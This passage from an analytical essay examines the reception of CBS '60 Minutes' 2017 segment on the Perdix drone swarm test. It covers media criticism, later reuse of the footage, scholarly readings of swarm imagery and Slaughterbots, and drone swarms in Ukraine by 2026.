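In *How '60 Minutes' Became a Pentagon Mouthpiece for Drone War*, published on the left-wing news site AlterNet, Lazare (2017) attacked the segment from the opposite political side. She noted that the Pentagon had cited the programme to support its own announcement a day later, and questioned whether CBS was still independent of its subject. Jim Naureckas, of the media-watch group Fairness & Accuracy in Reporting (FAIR), told her that it "sounds more like a public relations partnership than an act of journalism". In his view, the military had staged an event to show off a weapon, said openly that it wanted the world to see it, and found a network that worried mainly about whether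 its cameras could keep up. He thought autonomous drones called for "the greatest possible scrutiny", and disliked the "gee-whiz" comparison with nuclear weapons, which ignored the terror those weapons had caused.

Lazare's other objection was that the segment left out the people American drones had already killed. She cited estimates from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism of up to 966 civilians in Pakistan, 101 in Yemen and 10 in Somalia. Those deaths came from strikes by large drones under human control, and Perdix was unarmed, so they are not evidence about the machine CBS filmed. But Martin began with 15 years of drones that "conduct airstrikes" and later suggested that Perdix could hunt fleeing terrorists, so he could easily have included a sentence on the civilians killed in earlier strikes.

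Rogoway and Naureckas would both have liked a tougher interview with Selva, though they would have disagreed about almost everything in it. Rogoway would have asked why the Pentagon was holding back, and Naureckas what the weapons might do to people. Because their views on the weapons are so far apart, their shared complaint about the reporting is harder to dismiss as politics. The Nation's *The 14-Minute '60 Minutes' Infomercial for Cold War* had already made the same complaint about an earlier Martin report, on the risk of nuclear war, in which he mostly interviewed American officers and Western think-tank staff.

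The Russian state broadcaster RT repeated AlterNet's criticism less accurately. RT's *Pentagon & CBS join forces to unveil 'drone swarm' weapon* misidentifies the Marine captain from Quantico as the operator of the Perdix swarm. It also says that the military was looking into arming Perdix and that the drones were three years from the battlefield, both of which CBS had reported about the Quantico robots. Lazare's figures add up to 1,077 at most. RT added as many as 181 deaths in Afghanistan and wrote of "more than 1,000 civilians killed", which presents upper estimates as a minimum.

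### The case for CBS

Martin had answered part of the criticism before it appeared. "This is not just a drone stunt," he told CBS News for an article published on the day of the broadcast. "This was a real test for a real program." The evidence supports him. Roper's team did not yet know how well its software would work, and CBS would have had footage if the drones had dropped into the desert. CBS had also asked for the access, so Naureckas's picture of an event staged for the cameras goes too far.

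But a reporter can cover a real test uncritically, and Martin did not address the lack of independent voices in his answer. The possibility that the test would fail is also weaker evidence of CBS's independence than it seems, because it shows that the Pentagon took a risk, not that CBS would have questioned a success.

Martin's questioning of Selva about machines that kill is better evidence in CBS's favour. He got a senior officer to admit uncertainty in front of eight million people. AlterNet left the exchange out when it accused the programme of sidestepping ethics. Reporters who worked from the release had nothing like it, because the release contains no official doubts. Rogoway's complaint still applies to the part about the Sea Hunter, which came next.

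*60 Minutes* "did not immediately reply" when AlterNet asked for comment, and there is no known later response from the programme to either critic. CBS repeated the segment that August with a new written introduction, which WNU Editor (2017) copied in *The Next Generation Of Drones Will Revolutionise Warfare*. The new introduction adds the line "We saw it with our own eyes and captured it on camera" and omits Martin's remark from January that "no one knows exactly where it is headed".

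## Did the Perdix swarm become a standard image of military AI?

Perdix became a standard example for specialists, but probably not a standard image for anyone else. Writers on drone swarms still cite the China Lake test, and CBS still shows its film. However, some long and serious work on military swarms never mentions Perdix.

The idea of a military swarm was well established before CBS filmed the Perdix drones. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, published *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* in 2000. In October 2014, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report with the same title as the segment, *The Coming Swarm*, and he used the phrase again as the title of the first chapter of *Army of None*. A later writer's interest in swarms is therefore weak evidence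 that the broadcast had any influence, unless that writer also mentions Perdix.

### Where the footage went

CBS reran the whole segment on 20 August 2017. Its listing, 60 Minutes' *The Coming Swarm* (2017), repeated the comparison with nuclear weapons but omitted who had made it and that Roper had hedged.

The segment also opens "Military Drones", a compilation of full *60 Minutes* reports. The compilation ends with an item on German rearmament that CBS News first broadcast on 14 December 2025, so the compilation can't be older than that. The 2017 narration has no spoken update, so viewers still hear that a new generation of drones "is coming" and that Perdix could become operational "as early as this year". Unless CBS put a date on the screen, a new viewer could easily mistake a forecast almost nine years old for a current one.

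The next report, which CBS News first showed on 18 May 2025, profiles Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. The reporter, Sharyn Alfonsi, explains that an autonomous weapon can "identify, select, and engage targets" with no operator. Luckey wants one person to be able to command 100 aircraft, almost exactly the number of drones at China Lake. Nobody in either report mentions that Perdix carried no weapon. Shown back to back, the two reports make Perdix look like an early Anduril weapon, but its real similarity to Anduril's machines is software that lets one person direct many of them.

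The compilation also uses the word "swarm" loosely. For Perdix, it meant drones that divide a task by radio, but the third report uses it for the large number of drones that flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia in December 2023. A witness describes them arriving one at a time, as if on a conveyor belt, and nobody in the report offers evidence that they were coordinating.

By then David Martin was reporting on a different kind of drone. CBS (2025) listed a new report by him on 5 October, about Air Force plans to fly AI-piloted drones alongside aircraft with human pilots. Luckey had shown Alfonsi one of these drones, an uncrewed fighter jet called Fury. They are similar to the fighter-sized drones that Tyler Rogoway had wanted Martin to ask about in 2017.

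There is little documentation of the footage being reused outside CBS, and no well-known case of a documentary using it or a fact-checker correcting a mislabelled copy. People may have seen the swarm more often than this suggests, because editors could use the Pentagon's own video instead. But Goodwin (2021), a media scholar at the University of Melbourne, noted in his essay *The Swarm* that television news packages "regularly throw to file footage of menacing Predator drones". This is one scholar's impression, without a count, but it is easy to believe. A Predator is recognizable in a single shot, whereas it took golf cameramen and slow motion to make the Perdix drones visible at all, and in a wide shot the swarm looks like scattered specks.

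### The test as evidence

Hälterlein's *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (*European Journal of International Security*, 2025) uses the China Lake test as an example of how the American military designs robot swarms. It gives the number of drones, quotes the phrase about a distributed brain, and notes that commanders address the swarm rather than individual drones. Its footnotes for the test cite a 2019 article in Air Force Magazine and a 2022 paper from the Australian Army's research centre. The wording therefore comes from what the Pentagon wrote, not from the broadcast.

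Hälterlein's larger argument starts from complexity science, which studies systems whose overall behaviour arises from many parts reacting to one another. Ants find a short route to food this way, without any ant knowing the layout of the area. Military planners want the same adaptability from robots. But the behaviour of such a system is hard to predict from its parts, so Hälterlein argues that a machine modelled on a natural swarm has the risks of one as well as the benefits. Commanders have to leave the swarm enough freedom to adapt, but not so much that they risk losing control of it.

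Perdix is an awkward example for this argument. Hälterlein quotes a standard definition of swarm robotics in which each robot senses and communicates only locally and has no access to "global knowledge". But according to SCO, every Perdix communicates with every other, so each drone could have a fairly complete picture of the group. SCO also said that operators could predict what the swarm would do. Roper compared the drones to swarms in nature when describing them to the public, but that doesn't show that his engineers copied the rules ants or birds follow. The argument may well hold for later swarms with more freedom.

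Details have also shifted as writers repeated them. Hälterlein reports a near-term goal of a swarm of 1,000 drones, but in January 2017 the Pentagon had used that number for a production batch, so its meaning probably changed. He also attributes to SCO a passage in which a few drones "appear[ed] to crash", which sounds more like someone describing the video than like an official statement. If the remark is accurate, it fits Roper's later figure of more than 90 per cent surviving.

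Hälterlein does not say in his account of the test whether Perdix was armed. His article discusses robot swarms as possible autonomous weapons, and he introduces Perdix after an Air Force project for small loitering munitions, which circle an area and then dive on a target. A reader could easily assume that the 103 drones were weapons too. Such confusion is common in this field, and Bareis and Bächle observe in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that it is often "surprisingly unclear" which technologies people mean by "autonomous weapon systems".

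Campaigners have also featured swarms prominently. In February 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against autonomous weapons, released a podcast, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*, which discussed swarms as possible weapons of mass destruction. *Increasing complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organization PAX, has a chapter on swarms.

But Klare (2024) covered the history of American interest in swarms at length in The Nation without mentioning Perdix or the China Lake test. His article, *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried*, begins with Scharre's 2014 report and continues through Robert Work's time at the Pentagon to Replicator, the 2023 plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines. The test took place in the middle of that period, and Work had publicly promoted Perdix. The photograph above the article shows a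 soldier about to launch a drone in Afghanistan.

### *Slaughterbots*

The best-known film about a swarm of small drones is *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film that came out in November 2017, ten months after the broadcast. The Future of Life Institute made it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a professional film crew. It opens with a product launch, where a company's chief executive shows off a drone that, according to Longreads, fits in his palm and carries three grams of explosive. The drone recognizes a mannequin's face, dives at it and leaves a small hole in the forehead. The executive then shows an aircraft releasing drones in huge numbers and promises that $25 million will buy enough of them to kill half a city, "the bad half". In the rest of the film, unknown attackers use the drones to kill members of parliament and politically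 active students, whom the software picks out from their social media profiles.

| | Perdix at China Lake | The drones in *Slaughterbots* |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | No weapon | Three grams of explosive |
| Release | 103 drones from three fighter jets | Hundreds or thousands from an aeroplane |
| Human role | An operator gives the swarm a task | Someone sets the criteria for victims, and the drones find and kill them |
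| Face recognition | None shown | Used to find each victim |

*Slaughterbots* resembles the CBS segment as a whole more than it resembles Perdix. The segment showed a robot that hunted Martin by recognizing his face, then a general who could not say where this was heading, and later a swarm of tiny drones falling from jets. The film combines the robot and the drone in one machine. It also avoids a difficulty with arming Perdix, which weighs less than a standard hand grenade, by using a three-gram charge. That is about one per cent of a Perdix's weight, so the drone could carry it easily. Aiming the charge would be harder, because a winged drone that flies at 40 knots or more can't hover in front of someone's head.

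None of this shows that CBS influenced *Slaughterbots*, and none of the film's makers is known to have said it did. Russell (2022) dates his involvement to February 2013, when Human Rights Watch wrote to ask him to support a ban on killer robots. His view that such weapons would probably arrive in a cloud also appears in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, under the heading "The coming swarm". He has explained that the film was about scale, since one person can launch as many weapons as they can afford if nobody has to steer each one. He could have reached that idea without seeing Perdix, though the test made it easier to believe that an aircraft could release small drones in large numbers.

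### What scholars make of the image

Weber (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Sociotechnical Imaginary*, examines the shared images through which people understand military machines. She thinks *Slaughterbots* may be one of the most influential images of drones so far. She probably also had the Perdix test in mind, because the chapter's subtitle includes "Self-Healing Swarms" and the Pentagon said Perdix could self-heal.

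Jutta Weber thinks that military and Hollywood images both mislead. Armed forces and manufacturers present autonomous weapons as precise, clean and, more recently, "responsible". Hollywood shows a conscious machine that wants to wipe out humanity, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films. The exaggeration is useful to officials, who can reply that no expert expects Skynet and so avoid discussing the more ordinary danger of people launching large numbers of weapons that find their own victims. To an engineer, an autonomous weapon is more like a torpedo homing in on a ship than a person making a decision, because the software applies categories that people have chosen.

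Roper was an official, but his description of Perdix as "one distributed brain" could have come from a film, and several newspapers treated it that way. The way Perdix worked supports Weber, because people wrote the plays and chose which one to run. She considers *Slaughterbots* a better image because its drones have no minds or aims of their own. That's fair, but the film exaggerates how reliable such drones would be. Its drones hardly ever fail, and nobody manages to jam them.

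Mitch Goodwin writes about why swarms frighten people. He contrasts a single military drone, which works by staying out of sight, with a swarm, which is "an expression of extreme presence". He connects this fear with locusts and plagues, and with films from 2002 to 2004, including *I, Robot* and *The Matrix Revolutions*, in which machines or clones attack in overwhelming numbers. The Perdix footage, he wrote in 2021, "now seems historically quaint". By then companies were flying hundreds of illuminated drones in formation as entertainment. Those drones follow set paths, which the Perdix drones did not, but viewers can't see the difference. The remark suggests the footage dated quickly, although Goodwin evidently still thought it worth mentioning.

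Goodwin also quotes Roper as saying in 2019, when he was in charge of buying technology for the Air Force, that it would be "really, really good if we integrated these two programs". Goodwin takes the two programs to be artificial intelligence and swarming drones. If that reading is right, Roper, who had run Perdix, still regarded them as separate more than two years after the China Lake test. That makes the test an odd choice as an image of military AI, at least in the sense of machines that learn.

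Crogan's *Visions of Swarming Robots* does not discuss Perdix, although its references show that he was still working on the chapter in December 2017, when both the CBS film and the Pentagon's video were public. He examines the computer graphics that Scharre showed at a 2014 conference, in which robot ships and vehicles advance across a simplified map. Crogan objects that the map shows no villages, farmers or buses, so the hardest problem, telling fighters from civilians, never comes up. The same objection applies to the Perdix footage, which was filmed over an empty weapons range.

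### Ukraine, nine years later

CBS News' *Drone swarms*, an article published with a *60 Minutes* report broadcast on 29 March 2026, does not mention Perdix. The report, by Holly Williams, covered the drone war in Ukraine, where, by some estimates, drones now cause about 80 per cent of combat casualties on both sides. Martin had told viewers in January 2017 that the coming swarm was "already a military reality", but according to the article, many of Williams's sources expected swarms to be the next big breakthrough. Oleksandr Kamyshin, who designed Ukraine's drone programme, told her that Ukraine and Russia were both close, but "None got there yet." In the accompanying video, excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a speaker says that "a coordinated attack swarm" is the one big thing still to come.

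The two broadcasts do not strictly contradict each other. Ronan Sefton, an Army captain who studies the lessons of Ukraine, told Williams that people often debate what swarm technology means, and described it as many drones working together, perhaps with one person in control. The China Lake test meets that description. Kamyshin was talking about swarms that attack effectively in a real war, where an enemy will try to jam the radio links the drones depend on. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to jam Perdix at China Lake. Martin's phrase "military reality" was accurate for a successful test, but anyone who took it to mean something armies could use was misled.

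Armies made some progress in between. Hälterlein recounts that Israel used Legion-X, a swarm made by Elbit Systems, to search for targets and relay information in its fight with Hamas in May 2021. This was close to the scouting role planned for Perdix. In November 2024 Germany announced it would send Ukraine 4,000 HX-2 attack drones. Their manufacturer, Helsing, says several of them can form a swarm, but Kamyshin's answer sixteen months later suggests that the HX-2 had not yet given Ukraine the swarm he was waiting for.

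William McNulty, a retired Marine who invests in Ukrainian drone companies, told Williams he feared that next a missile would fly over Kyiv and release, instead of cluster munitions, small drones "that are then going to hunt anything that moves".
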